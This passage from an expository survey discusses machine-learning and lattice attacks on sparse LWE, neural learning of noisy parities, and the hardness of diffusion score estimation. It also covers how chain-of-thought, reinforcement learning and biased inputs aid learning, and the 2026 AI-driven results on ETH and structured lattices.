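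Alfarano and colleagues used larger training sets and repeated examples to raise the limit from three cruel entries to eight. They also improved the recovery of cool entries with a better form of regression, which involves no neural network.

The effect of repetition is clearest in their experiments without lattice reduction, in dimension 64 with a 20-bit modulus. The networks recovered secrets with three ones from a million examples, each used once. With six ones and noisy answers, they succeeded only with 50 million examples, each used 20 times, which is a billion training examples, counting repeats, to find one of about 75 million possible secrets. As with sparse parity, the amount of training needed rose steeply with the number of relevant entries.

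With reduced data and a secret of 70 ones, Alfarano and colleagues counted how many guesses about the cruel entries they had to draw from the network before one was right. Doubling the total amount of training divided this number by about 1.6 when each example appeared once, but by about 3.9 when each appeared 50 times. Larger networks did not help. These measurements come from a single secret and use the best of eight training runs at each setting. Reusing data also makes single-index models easier to learn, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism is at work here.

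The table lists the main results. The last column gives the most non-zero entries that Cool & Cruel recovered in the same setting.

| Work | Dimension and modulus | Non-zero entries recovered | Training data | Computing | Cool & Cruel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues, 2022 | 128, 8 bits | 3 (ones) | 5 million original examples | 46 hours on two GPUs | – |
| Li and colleagues | 350, 32 bits | 60 (ones) | 4 million reduced examples | about 250 hours | – |
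| Wenger and colleagues, 2024 | 512, 12 bits | 9 (from −2 to 2) | 2 million reduced examples | 90,000 CPU-hours, 2,000 GPU-hours | 11 |
| Wenger and colleagues, 2024 | 1,024, 50 bits | 17 (1 or −1) | 2 million reduced examples | 31,000 CPU-hours, 5,400 GPU-hours | 20 |
| Alfarano and colleagues | 256, 12 bits | 14 (ones) | 4 million reduced examples, used 15 times | 100,000 CPU-hours, one GPU per network | 12 |
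| Alfarano and colleagues | 256, 20 bits | 70 (ones) | 100 million reduced examples, used 5 times | about 10 million CPU-hours, one GPU per network | 22 |

Alfarano and colleagues report the best results from 80 trained networks. They also report recovering a secret with 75 ones in dimension 512 with a 41-bit modulus, but they trained that network on synthetic data that imitated the output of lattice reduction. With real reduced data, the most ones they recovered in that setting was 70. Synthetic and real data gave similar results where they tested both.

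### Do AI attacks match classical ones?

Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *TAPAS*, released five data sets of reduced examples so that AI researchers could work on LWE without doing the reduction themselves. They state that AI attacks "match or outperform classical attacks in certain settings", which are weakened versions of LWE with realistic dimensions and moduli but sparse secrets.

The statement also depends on counting Cool & Cruel as an AI attack, which Saxena and colleagues do because it uses linear regression. Alfarano and colleagues, several of whom also worked on TAPAS, describe it as a method without machine learning. In the 2024 benchmark, Cool & Cruel recovered secrets with more non-zero entries than the transformers did in all six settings. In the ten comparisons with the TAPAS data, the transformers did better in three, equally well in one and worse in six. The three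 where they did better all had a large modulus relative to the dimension, which is where lattice reduction works best. The secrets in these tests had only three or four cruel entries, because Saxena and colleagues chose secrets that existing attacks were likely to recover.

Most of the computation is also classical and happens before training starts. In the benchmark's 12-bit setting, lattice reduction took 28 of the 36 hours, with 3,216 processors running in parallel. The largest TAPAS data set, with 400 million examples in dimension 256, took 40 million processor-hours to produce. In the baseline tests, training a network took at most three days on one GPU. Researchers can reuse a reduced data set for several secrets in experiments, but they must train a new network for each secret.

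The classical side of the comparison was weak too. In the benchmark, a standard lattice attack recovered nothing after more than 1,100 hours. Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues (2026), in *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE*, replied that the benchmark had left out well-known variants of this attack that exploit sparse secrets. They tested one variant on secrets with 11 non-zero entries in the 12-bit setting. It succeeded in five of six attempts, using at most 523 processor-hours and six GPU-hours on average. Cool & Cruel had succeeded in two of ten, using about 4,500 processor-hours and 26 GPU-hours. The newer test used a faster GPU, but that does not explain the difference in processor time or success rate. The variant also recovered secrets with 12 non-zero entries.

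Karenin and colleagues also proved that Cool & Cruel is a version of a lattice attack published in 2017. They suggest that the SALSA networks carry out a similar attack in a form that is hard to inspect, since the networks train on the same reduced equations and learn to distinguish LWE answers from random ones. If they are right, training finds a statistical test for a signal that lattice reduction has already made detectable.

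After these experiments, Alfarano and colleagues reported stronger results, and they say their method outperforms approaches without machine learning at comparable budgets. But their tables compare it with Cool & Cruel, not with the variants that Karenin and colleagues tested, and the two groups used different kinds of secret. A trained network may now be the best attack on some sparse secrets, but these comparisons do not establish that.

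### Distance from real parameters

The smallest version of Kyber has dimension 512 and modulus 3,329. Its secret entries range from −3 to 3, and on average about 352 of the 512 are non-zero. At that dimension and modulus, the benchmark's best transformer result was a secret with nine non-zero entries, recovered in one of ten attempts. A standard setting for homomorphic encryption has dimension 1,024 and a 26-bit modulus. Its secret entries are equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, so about 683 are non-zero, and the transformers' best result there was a secret with ten non-zero entries.

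The records of 60 or more non-zero entries come from settings with much larger moduli for their dimension. Wenger and colleagues note in the benchmark that LWE in any fixed dimension is known to become easy once the modulus is large enough. Some homomorphic encryption schemes use sparse secrets. One uses a secret with 64 non-zero entries, fewer than the networks have recovered, but its dimension is 16,384, which is 32 times as large as 512. Karenin and colleagues conclude that the benchmark settings do not threaten existing systems, though they come close to the sparse secrets that efficient schemes use.

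### Networks for noisy parities

With modulus 2, every coefficient is 0 or 1, so lattice reduction cannot make the numbers smaller. In *Practically Solving LPN in High Noise Regimes Faster Using Neural Networks*, Jiang, Wen and Chen (2023) trained two-layer networks directly on noisy parities. For a 26-bit secret with 49.8% of the labels flipped, their method took 66 minutes on eight GPUs. An earlier algorithm based on guessing and Gaussian elimination took 3.12 days on 64 processor cores.

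This is a large improvement over that algorithm, but a 26-bit secret has only 67 million possible values. The standard fast Walsh–Hadamard transform can score all of them against the data with about 1.7 billion additions, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. Cryptographic proposals use secrets with hundreds of bits. For larger problems, Jiang and colleagues suggest first using another algorithm to reduce the number of unknown bits, then applying their networks.

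### A distribution that diffusion models could not learn

The hardness of LWE also implies a limit on diffusion models. These models learn the score of a distribution, which gives the direction in which the probability density rises fastest at each point and noise level. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (Song, 2024) proved that if standard lattice assumptions hold, no polynomial-time method can learn accurate scores for every distribution from examples alone.

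The proof uses distributions called Gaussian pancakes. Their points follow an ordinary bell curve in every direction except a secret direction u, along which they gather in thin, evenly spaced layers. If Q is the density of the bell curve in d dimensions, the density of the pancakes is

$$P_u(x)=Q(x)\,T(u\cdot x),$$

where the function T has peaks at the positions of the layers. Earlier work had shown that for suitable spacing and thickness, telling pancakes from a plain bell curve is at least as hard as LWE.

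The argument turns a good score estimator into a detector:

1. A diffusion model with accurate scores at every noise level generates samples from nearly the right distribution.
2. If accurate scores for the pancakes were almost the same as those for the bell curve, the model would generate a plain bell curve. The scores must therefore differ measurably at some noise level.
3. The bell curve's scores are known exactly, so comparing them with the learned scores reveals whether the data contain layers.

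An average error of order 1/√(log d) is small enough for this test if the layers are not too thin and the two distributions differ substantially. A fast algorithm with that accuracy would therefore also break the lattice assumption.

The only obstacle is learning the scores. Ordinary networks can represent the pancakes' scores efficiently, and someone who knows the secret direction can write down accurate scores. In the hard cases, a polynomial number of examples is enough to find that direction by exhaustive search. The result does not settle whether natural data are hard to learn, since pancakes are artificial. Finding realistic assumptions about data that rule out pancakes is an open problem, according to Song.

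In the matrix problem that Montanari and Vu studied, a diffusion model's failure is easy to see because the model generates almost nothing but zeros. A model that fails to learn the pancakes could instead generate plain bell-curve samples. If the lattice assumption holds, no polynomial-time test could detect that error without being given the secret direction.

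## When the network, the data or the training signal helps

Limits on what training can find usually assume that the network starts from random weights, that its inputs are random, and that the final label is the only feedback. If the starting weights, inputs or feedback carry extra information, a pattern that training could not find can become easy to learn. For example, transformers recovered much larger learning with errors (LWE) secrets after lattice reduction was used to preprocess their training data. However, some kinds of help require a designer who already knows the hidden pattern.

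### Starting weights that contain an algorithm

The most extreme kind of help is a network with a learning algorithm built into its starting weights. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that if some polynomial-time algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, then SGD can too, by training a suitable network of polynomial size on one example at a time. The starting weights don't depend on which function in the class is the target, so for parity the designer would build in Gaussian elimination without knowing the secret bits.

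The theorem doesn't make noisy parities easy to learn. Setting up a network efficiently and training it for polynomially many steps is a polynomial-time algorithm. If no such algorithm learns noisy parities, then no efficiently chosen starting weights will let the network learn them.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, describe a construction in which gradient steps write data into memory. Suppose that labels are 0 or 1 and that part of the network computes

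$$f_w(x)=1-w\cdot\Phi(x),$$

where Φ is a set of functions that the designer has chosen and the weights w start at zero. This part initially predicts 1 for every input, so only examples with label 0 produce an error. With squared loss and a learning rate of 1, a single step sets w to the batch average of Φ(x), with every example labelled 1 counted as zero. The weights now hold the answer to a query about the data. The rest of the network sits on flat parts of its response functions, where the gradient is zero, so training leaves it unchanged. It uses the stored answer to set up the next query, which the next step writes into other weights.

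### Precision and batch size

Gaussian elimination needs individual examples, but a gradient is an average over a batch of examples. If the batch has only one example, the gradient depends on that example alone. With larger batches, a network can still isolate an example if the gradients are precise enough.

In a batch of 64, the fraction of examples with a given property is a multiple of 1/64. If the error in computing it is less than 1/128, rounding recovers the exact count. The procedure counts the examples whose first bit is 0 and those whose first bit is 1, then picks one of the two values with probability proportional to its count. It then takes a fresh batch and does the same for the second bit, looking only at examples that begin with the chosen value. When exactly one example in a batch matches all the choices so far, each remaining count of 1s equals that example's bit in that position.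 The number of batches needed to extract one random example this way is proportional to the input length.

Let b be the batch size, and suppose the computer rounds each gradient to a multiple of ρ. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues proved that if bρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. If bρ² exceeds a constant times log n, SGD can do no more than a statistical query algorithm, because the batch average is then so close to the true average that rounding hides the difference. With ten bits of precision (ρ = 1/1,024), the first result applies to batches of up to 127 examples, and the second applies to batches of well over a million. Nobody knows how powerful SGD is between those sizes.

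Full-batch training, which uses the same m examples at every step, can also imitate any learner if ρ is below 1/(8m). Averaging is therefore an obstacle only when combined with rounding or noise, but very little noise is enough. Abbe and Sandon studied gradient descent on the whole data distribution, with random noise added to the weights at each step. For large n, it fails to learn parities in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, even if the variance of the noise is only 2^(−n/10). At n = 500, these figures are about 10¹⁵ steps and a variance of about 10⁻¹⁵. Noise that small in the labels would not affect Gaussian elimination, because rounding would remove it.

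These theorems show what gradient descent can do in principle. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues do not think deep learning in practice works like their constructions, which need extremely specific starting weights.

### What ordinary starting weights rule out

Ordinary fully connected networks start from random weights, so the symmetry argument from sparse parity applies to them. A network that can learn one function can also learn every version of it with the input positions shuffled. If the initial weights are drawn from a normal distribution, it can also learn every version with the inputs rotated.

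Abbe and Boix-Adserà used this argument to determine which functions of n bits such networks can learn at least slightly better than chance when trained by gradient descent with a little added noise. The function must have a noticeable correlation with a product of either a few bits or nearly all of them. With 50 bits, there are 1,225 products of two bits and equally many of 48, but about 126 trillion products of 25, and no query can correlate noticeably with more than a tiny fraction of those. Two-layer networks can already learn, in this weak sense, every function that deeper fully connected ones can.

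Other designs have fewer symmetries. Training a convolutional network, for instance, is unaffected only by shifts of the input (if the network treats opposite edges as joined), so the same argument rules out less. Universality gets around the argument by deliberately breaking the symmetry, giving particular weights particular roles before training begins.

### Splitting a parity into steps

Intermediate results can help an ordinary network without any change to its starting weights. Suppose ten of 50 bits are secret and have the following values in one example.

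| Secret bit | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Running product | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Each running product depends on only two known values, the previous product and one more input bit. The last product is the label. A learner that sees the second and third products can multiply them, which cancels everything except the third secret bit. It then has to find which of the 50 input bits always equals the result.

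The running products turn one search among 10.3 billion sets into ten searches among 50 candidates each. After 20 examples, the expected number of wrong candidates left across all ten searches is about 0.0005. Without the running products, 44 examples would narrow down the sets about as well, so the products save little data but far more computation. With only the final label, online SGD would need about 50⁹ steps, or 2 × 10¹⁵, at the conjectured rate.

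The catch is that nobody can write out the running products without knowing which bits are secret.

*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) credits Kim and Suzuki with a 2024 proof that transformers can learn parities efficiently from such steps. This is called chain-of-thought supervision, and its training data contain the reasoning as well as the answer. A model trained this way still has to write out the steps whenever it answers, but Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues proved that further training can remove that need. Their simplified one-layer transformer first learns all the running products. In each later phase, the training data omit the earliest remaining product, and the position that used to output it must output the next one directly. The network already gives weight to the earlier bits, so it has only one new bit to find. After the last phase, it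 computes the whole parity in one pass, correctly on every input.

Each phase needs a batch of about n³ examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For ten secret bits among 50, that is 1.25 million examples across all phases. The proof assumes a response function that already outputs 0 for even sums and 1 for odd ones, so the network only has to learn which bits to add.

An experiment without that assumption trained a two-layer ReLU network with 25 input bits, 12 secret bits and 10% of the labels flipped. The network also received 11 partial parities as hints, which training gradually replaced with zeros. It learned to predict the label without the hints, while a network that never had them failed. Training on a random mixture of all the stages also worked, so the hints did not have to disappear in any particular order.

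Removing the steps can make a model more fragile. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues also trained transformers to keep a running total modulo a small number over 15 to 25 additions. Networks trained on only the final total failed, while those trained on every intermediate total succeeded. Networks trained with the intermediate totals gradually removed often succeeded too, but they did much worse on numbers drawn from a different distribution, which suggests that they had found a shortcut suited to the training data.

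### The globality barrier

Other tasks besides parity are easy to carry out step by step but hard to learn from final answers. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, studied a graph task in which 2n vertices form either one ring or two separate rings of n vertices. The network receives the list of edges and has to decide whether two marked vertices are connected. With n = 7 there are only 14 edges, and following them from one marked vertex shows whether it is connected to the other. But any six edges look the same in both cases, so a learner has to consider at least seven together to get any information about the answer. A transformer with 10 million parameters did not learn the task for n = 7 or more within 100,000 steps, although each step used 512 fresh examples, or about 51 million in total.

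They define the globality of a task as the smallest number of input symbols one must consider together to get noticeable information about the answer, given the overall count of each symbol. They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance only if this number stays constant as the input grows. For a version of their task with one or three rings, they prove that training with the exact average gradient fails.

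The proof of the barrier still applies when a model has a scratchpad (space to write intermediate text before it answers) if training rewards only the final answer. But if the training data include useful intermediate results, each step can have low globality even when the whole task doesn't.

The form of the steps also affects how well the skill transfers to longer inputs. In an "inductive" scratchpad, each new step depends only on the question and the previous state. Transformers trained with this format on parities of up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55 bits, whereas an earlier method added roughly ten bits to the training length. For addition, the range grew from 10 digits to 18, or from 4 to 26 with a different layout of the numbers.

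### Rare worked examples and reinforcement learning

Language models first learn to predict the next symbol in a large body of text, which may contain only a few worked solutions to a given kind of problem. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) uses parity to show how reinforcement learning can help when worked solutions are rare in the text.

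The task was the parity of all 50 input bits, so there was no secret set to find. A fraction p of the training sequences contained every running product, and the rest gave only the answer. With p = 0.25, transformers still performed at chance when they always chose the most likely next symbol, even after training on about 10 million sequences. The symmetry argument doesn't rule out learning this parity, since it involves every bit, but the networks did not learn to produce it directly.

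They had learned the worked examples, though. When they chose symbols at random according to their predicted probabilities, they wrote out all the steps correctly a quarter of the time and guessed the rest of the time, which gives an accuracy of 62.5%. Their most likely answers did not show this ability because those answers stopped after one symbol. The first symbol of a worked example is the first input bit, while a model that cannot compute the parity gives both possible short answers equal probability. The most likely first symbol is therefore always the first input bit. Given that symbol, the sequence continues with probability 2p/(1 + p) and stops with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p), so continuing is more likely only if p is above 1/3. For p = 0.25, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, so the model stops. Experiments with 25 bits found the same threshold.

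Reinforcement learning shifts this balance toward long answers. Out of 100 generated answers, 25 are long and correct, and 75 are short, of which about half happen to be right. If training keeps only the correct answers, the long ones make up 40%, which is already above the threshold. The odds of a long answer double with each round, so even if only 1% of the original sequences contain the steps, six rounds are enough. In the experiments, accuracy jumped to 100% after a tiny fraction of the number of sequences used in the earlier training. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues proved a version of this for a simpler model, where the total work is polynomial as long as the share of worked examples is not exponentially small.

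The same pattern appeared in multiplication. Models that had seen few written-out calculations went from almost no correct answers to nearly 100% after reinforcement learning. In the hardest case, with seven-digit numbers and written-out calculations in only 10% of the data, training before reinforcement learning had not taught the model the method, and reinforcement learning also failed. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar effect on grade-school mathematics problems when only 5% of its fine-tuning examples included the reasoning.

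The reward therefore reinforces things a model can already do some of the time, and the model did not learn the running products from it. The experiments assume that the training data includes correct solutions written by someone, which Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues consider a natural way to view internet text. This assumption is plausible for arithmetic and other public procedures. For a parity over a secret set of bits, worked examples would exist only if someone who knew the set had produced them.

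### Choosing the inputs

Changing which inputs appear in training can make a hidden pattern easier to find, even if the labels follow the same rule. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where training on a different distribution makes learning easier on the original one.

Their main example is the parity of 25 secret bits out of 50. Suppose each bit is −1 only 2% of the time. About 37% of the examples contain exactly one −1, and in those, the label is −1 exactly when that bit is in the secret set. It takes about 600 examples from this biased distribution, on average, for every bit to be the only −1 at least once, which reveals the whole set. If some labels are wrong, a majority vote over more examples corrects them.

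Medvedev and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 1,024 neurons on a mixture in which half the inputs were biased in this way and half were uniform. They used ordinary SGD with 64 fresh examples per step and up to 5% wrong labels. After a million steps, the network predicted the parity on uniform inputs. A network trained only on uniform inputs did not, and neither did one trained only on biased inputs. Biased examples rarely contain more than three −1s among the secret bits, so they reveal which bits matter but don't train the network on typical uniform inputs, where about half the bits are −1.

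For noisy parities in general, they proved that a simple algorithm needs about n² examples from a mixture of this kind, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their guarantee for a modified form of SGD requires on the order of n⁹ examples, so it is still much weaker than the experimental result.

The order of the training data seems to matter less than the mixture. Medvedev and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Cornacchia and Mossel, in which a network learned parities by training first on biased inputs and then on uniform ones. They argue that a single mixed distribution can replace this curriculum, as it did in the experiments with hints that gradually disappeared.

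Preparing biased inputs doesn't require knowing the secret set, but someone must be able to label them correctly. Training on such inputs is close to letting the learner submit a list of questions in advance. Medvedev and colleagues proved that the two settings are essentially equivalent when the training distribution may depend on the class of functions but not on the particular target. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some functions that small circuits can compute are hard to learn even if the learner can choose each question after seeing the previous answers. The equivalence then implies that no training distribution chosen without knowledge of the target can make all of these functions easy to learn.

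A designer who knows the target can help much more by choosing inputs that reveal it. In a construction by Daniely and Malach from 2020, half the inputs are uniform, and in each of the others all the secret bits have the same value. Any two secret bits then agree in 75% of examples, compared with 50% for other pairs, so the secret set can be identified from the inputs without any labels. Medvedev and colleagues went further and encoded a complete description of the target function in the input distribution, for a specially built network to decode. They call this a form of "cheating", because the network gets the answer from the inputs without using the labels.

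Srebro, in *Is A Good Input Distribution All You Need?*, suggests that every function a neural network can represent may be easy to learn with the right inputs. It is an open problem whether this holds for ordinary networks, which cannot decode messages encoded in the inputs. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves the weaker claim that a class of functions can be learnable when trained on some other distribution but not when trained on the test distribution.

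### What could happen by accident

The kinds of help differ in how much their supplier has to know.

| Help | What the supplier needs | Could ordinary training provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights with a built-in learner | An efficient learning algorithm | Very unlikely with random weights |
| Worked steps for a public procedure | The procedure | Yes, if people have written them down |
| Running products of secret bits | The secret set | No, unless someone who knows it writes them |
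| Rewards for correct answers | A way to check answers | Yes, but the model must already succeed sometimes |
| Strongly biased inputs | Correct labels for them | Yes |
| Inputs in which the secret bits agree | The secret set | Only if the bits are related for another reason |

Biased inputs are the most likely source of accidental help, because natural data are never uniform, but a slight bias is useless. If the bits are independent and each has average value μ, the covariance of the label with any of the k secret bits is μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²), while its covariance with other bits is zero. With ten secret bits and μ = 0.1, the signal is about one billionth, and finding it takes around 10¹⁸ examples. With μ = 0.5, where three quarters of the values are +1, about 350,000 examples reduce the noise to the size of the signal. With μ = 0.96, a few dozen are enough. Text is often very skewed, since any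 particular word is absent from most passages, so a rule that combines ten such features could be much easier to learn from text than from random bits. However, none of the experiments on biased inputs used text, and features of real text depend on one another, which may strengthen the signal or hide it.

A hidden rule might also have simpler correlations. If these form a staircase, training can find the bits one at a time, so someone who wanted the rule to stay hard to learn would have to avoid them. A network that starts from another model's weights rather than random ones can also inherit useful structure that nobody designed for the task. None of this help is available for learning a parity over a secret set, with nearly uniform inputs and no record of the intermediate products, unless someone who knows the set provides it.

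## How firm the hardness conjectures are

Every computational threshold is a conjecture, and researchers have had to withdraw several claims about what fast methods cannot do. One was the conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing data would not help SGD learn single-index models. Most of the failed claims involved noiseless data, extra algebraic structure or a very precise running time. The main conjectures about noisy planted problems have survived so far, including through 2026, when AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory.

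### Exact data and lattice reduction

In one clustering problem, data points in d dimensions have a hidden direction in which every point's coordinate is exactly +1 or −1. In all other directions the points follow a bell curve, and an unknown linear transformation distorts the data. The task is to sort the points into the +1 and −1 groups. For d = 100, low-degree tests need about d² = 10,000 points. Lower bounds for sum-of-squares methods, which replace a hard search with increasingly large convex optimization problems, also suggested that efficient algorithms need more points than the task itself requires. But *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, by Zadik, Song, Wein and Bruna, gives a polynomial-time algorithm that needs only d + 1 points, or 101.

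Their method uses the fact that any d + 1 points in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, which means we can multiply each point by a suitable number and the results will add up to zero. We can compute these multipliers from the data. Along the hidden direction, each point contributes only +1 or −1, so the multipliers themselves add up to zero when each is given the right sign. For example, three points in a plane might have the multipliers −1.857, 1 and 2.857. Flipping the sign of the second gives −1.857 − 1 + 2.857 = 0, so the first and third points belong to one group and the second to the other.

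With 101 points there are about 10³⁰ ways to choose the signs, too many to try. The LLL algorithm, which Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982, finds the right signs quickly by constructing a lattice in which they correspond to an unusually short vector. LLL may return a vector about 2⁵⁰ times longer than the shortest one, so it is guaranteed to work only if the multipliers have several thousand binary digits, enough to rule out accidental solutions of that size. In practice LLL usually does better than its guarantee.

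A little noise makes the method fail. If the multipliers are scaled so that a random choice of signs gives a sum of about 1, an error of 0.001 makes around 10²⁷ choices fit as well as the correct one. With more points, only the correct choice would fit, but LLL would no longer be guaranteed to find it.

*On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) gives evidence that noise can make a problem hard for every fast algorithm, not only LLL. In the problem it studies, the label is a rapidly oscillating cosine of the input's projection onto a hidden direction. LLL recovers the direction if the errors in the labels are exponentially small in d. If the errors shrink only as an inverse power of d, any polynomial-time learner would yield a fast quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems.

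These results used LLL, an algorithm that was already almost 40 years old. Like Gaussian elimination on noiseless parities, LLL exploits exact relations that low-degree tests cannot detect. Gradient descent is unlikely to find such a method by accident, because networks usually train with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers.

### A counterexample that tolerates noise

Examples like these led researchers to restrict the low-degree hypothesis to algorithms that still work when some of the data are wrong. In 2018 Hopkins stated a precise version for planted problems that look the same after any relabelling of their vertices, as planted clique does, and whose pure-noise data have independent entries. Under this conjecture, if polynomials of degree D fail on such a problem, no noise-tolerant algorithm succeeds in time of about n^D, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Holmgren and Wein found a counterexample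 in 2020, but it depended on how Hopkins had defined noise, and a small change to the wording excluded it.

In 2025, Buhai, Hsieh, Jain and Kothari found a counterexample that the change does not exclude. They planted a pattern in a random graph so that tests of degree up to nearly n fail to detect it, yet a noise-tolerant algorithm detects it in time n^O(log n). If n = 10,000 and tests fail up to degree n^0.9, or about 4,000, the conjecture predicts a running time of around 10^16,000 steps, whereas n^(log₂ n) is about 10^53.

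The construction uses polynomials over a finite field, which are also the basis of many error-correcting codes. Take, for example, the line y = a + bt modulo 11, where a and b are secret random numbers. Its values at any two points are independent and uniformly random, so a test that looks at two values at a time cannot distinguish them from noise, but any three values satisfy an exact equation. For a polynomial of degree 1,000, any 1,001 values look random. Low-degree tests fail because each of their terms involves only a few entries of the data. Decoding algorithms, however, can reconstruct the polynomial even when many of the values are wrong.

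Noise therefore does not fully protect against algebraic methods. However, the algorithm for this counterexample takes quasi-polynomial time. Versions that use hypergraphs, in which an edge can join more than two vertices, have algorithms that come closer to polynomial time but do not reach it. Most researchers rely on a weaker claim, that no polynomial-time algorithm exists if low-degree tests fail at degrees somewhat above log n. This claim has not been refuted for problems that satisfy Hopkins's conditions. Buhai and colleagues also constructed a problem in which the entries of the pure-noise data depend on one another. The largest eigenvalue of a matrix detects the pattern in polynomial time in this problem, although low-degree tests fail, so the condition that the entries are independent is necessary.

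The planted pattern in the counterexample is a disguised codeword, which someone has to design. The counterexample did not change the threshold of any problem that researchers had studied for its own sake. The most worrying possibility is that a natural problem has structure of this kind that no one has noticed.

### The conjectures that fell in October 2026

In October 2026, AI systems refuted three well-known conjectures about worst-case hardness and proved a fourth, according to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026).

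| Conjecture | What it claimed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | Finding three numbers that add up to zero among n numbers takes about n² steps | False: n^1.9992 steps are enough |
| All-pairs shortest paths | Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points takes about n³ steps | False for integer distances: n^2.9995 steps are enough |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | Solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0 | False: the exponent can grow slightly more slowly than n |
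| Unique Games | For certain systems of equations, satisfying even 1% is NP-hard when 99% can be satisfied | True |

The first two improvements are tiny. With a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1% smaller than n², and constant factors could easily outweigh the difference.

The ETH concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent of order n·log log n/√(log n). For a million variables, the factor multiplying n is about 0.97, ignoring constants. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's settings that it searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough to benefit. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026),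 Lance Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method that practical SAT solvers use.

Anthropic refuted the hypothesis independently. According to *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input, using 14 million output tokens, roughly the length of a hundred books.

These refutations weaken one argument for the planted clique conjecture, which is that decades of attempts to find a faster algorithm have failed. The 3SUM conjecture had similar support, mainly that many people had failed to find a faster algorithm and that 15 to 20 other problems would also become easier if one existed. But the planted clique conjecture is also supported by proofs that whole families of algorithms fail. Refuting it would also take a larger improvement. Lowering an exponent from 2 to 1.9992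 is enough to refute the 3SUM conjecture, while refuting the planted clique conjecture requires a polynomial-time algorithm where only quasi-polynomial ones are known.

### Which planted problems depended on the ETH

Researchers assume the hardness of planted clique and learning parity with noise (LPN) directly, while the hardness of learning with errors (LWE) follows from the conjectured worst-case hardness of lattice problems. None of the main conjectures about planted problems relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The proofs that statistical query algorithms and low-degree tests fail require no unproved assumption.

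The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't give a faster attack on standard LPN either. A typical equation involves about half of the n secret bits, and splitting it into conditions on three variables takes about n/2 extra variables. With at least n equations, the translated problem has at least about n²/2 variables, so solving it takes longer than testing all 2ⁿ secrets. As Computational Complexity explains, the algorithm gives nothing new for Subset Sum or the Traveling Salesman problem because their translations also need too many variables.

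The new algorithm does refute some stronger assumptions. One is that solving a system of noisy equations takes 2^(cn) steps even when each equation involves only three secret bits and the number of equations is proportional to n. This assumption is at least as strong as the ETH. For such systems, the translation adds only a number of variables proportional to n, so the algorithm solves them in subexponential time. This does not affect the belief that they have no polynomial-time algorithm.

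OpenAI's mathematical results provide little evidence about planted problems. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, reports that OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems, using roughly three hours of computing for each one it solved, and released 372 results. Planted clique may be missing from the published collection because the model failed to solve it or because nobody gave it the problem. Even a failure would be weak evidence, because the model solved only about a tenth of the problems it tried. Aaronson also noted that the release contained no cryptography, and that AI companies had begun discreetly testing whether their models could break important cryptographic systems.

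### Lattices with and without structure

Anthropic published results of such tests on November 30. They concern the lattice problems behind LWE, and they distinguish between structured and unstructured lattices.

In ordinary LWE, every coefficient in every equation is random. Structured versions save space by deriving the coefficients of many equations from one random list. For example, the row (4, 1, 7, 2) is followed by (−2, 4, 1, 7), where each number has moved one place to the right and the last has wrapped around to the front and changed sign. A list of 256 numbers produces a square block of 65,536 coefficients this way. Practical schemes arrange several such blocks in a square grid. The length of each list is called the degree n, and the number of blocks along each side of the grid is the rank k. ML-KEM, the encryption standard based on Kyber, uses n = 256 and k = 2, 3 or 4.

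Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that exploits this repetition. For any fixed rank, its running time is n^O(log n), which is quasi-polynomial. Shortly before the announcement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that structured LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the constants appeared to make the attack impractical. In a later update, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, he added that the running time also grows exponentially with a power of the rank. The effect on encryption may therefore depend on whether anyone can reduce the running time.

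CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers who had seen the results in advance, estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to attack the smallest versions of the two main standards. That is far more than n^(log₂ n), which is only 2⁶⁴ for n = 256. The speedup appears only as n grows, but those standards keep n at 256 and increase security by raising the rank. The older attacks are also impractical, though they require much less computation.

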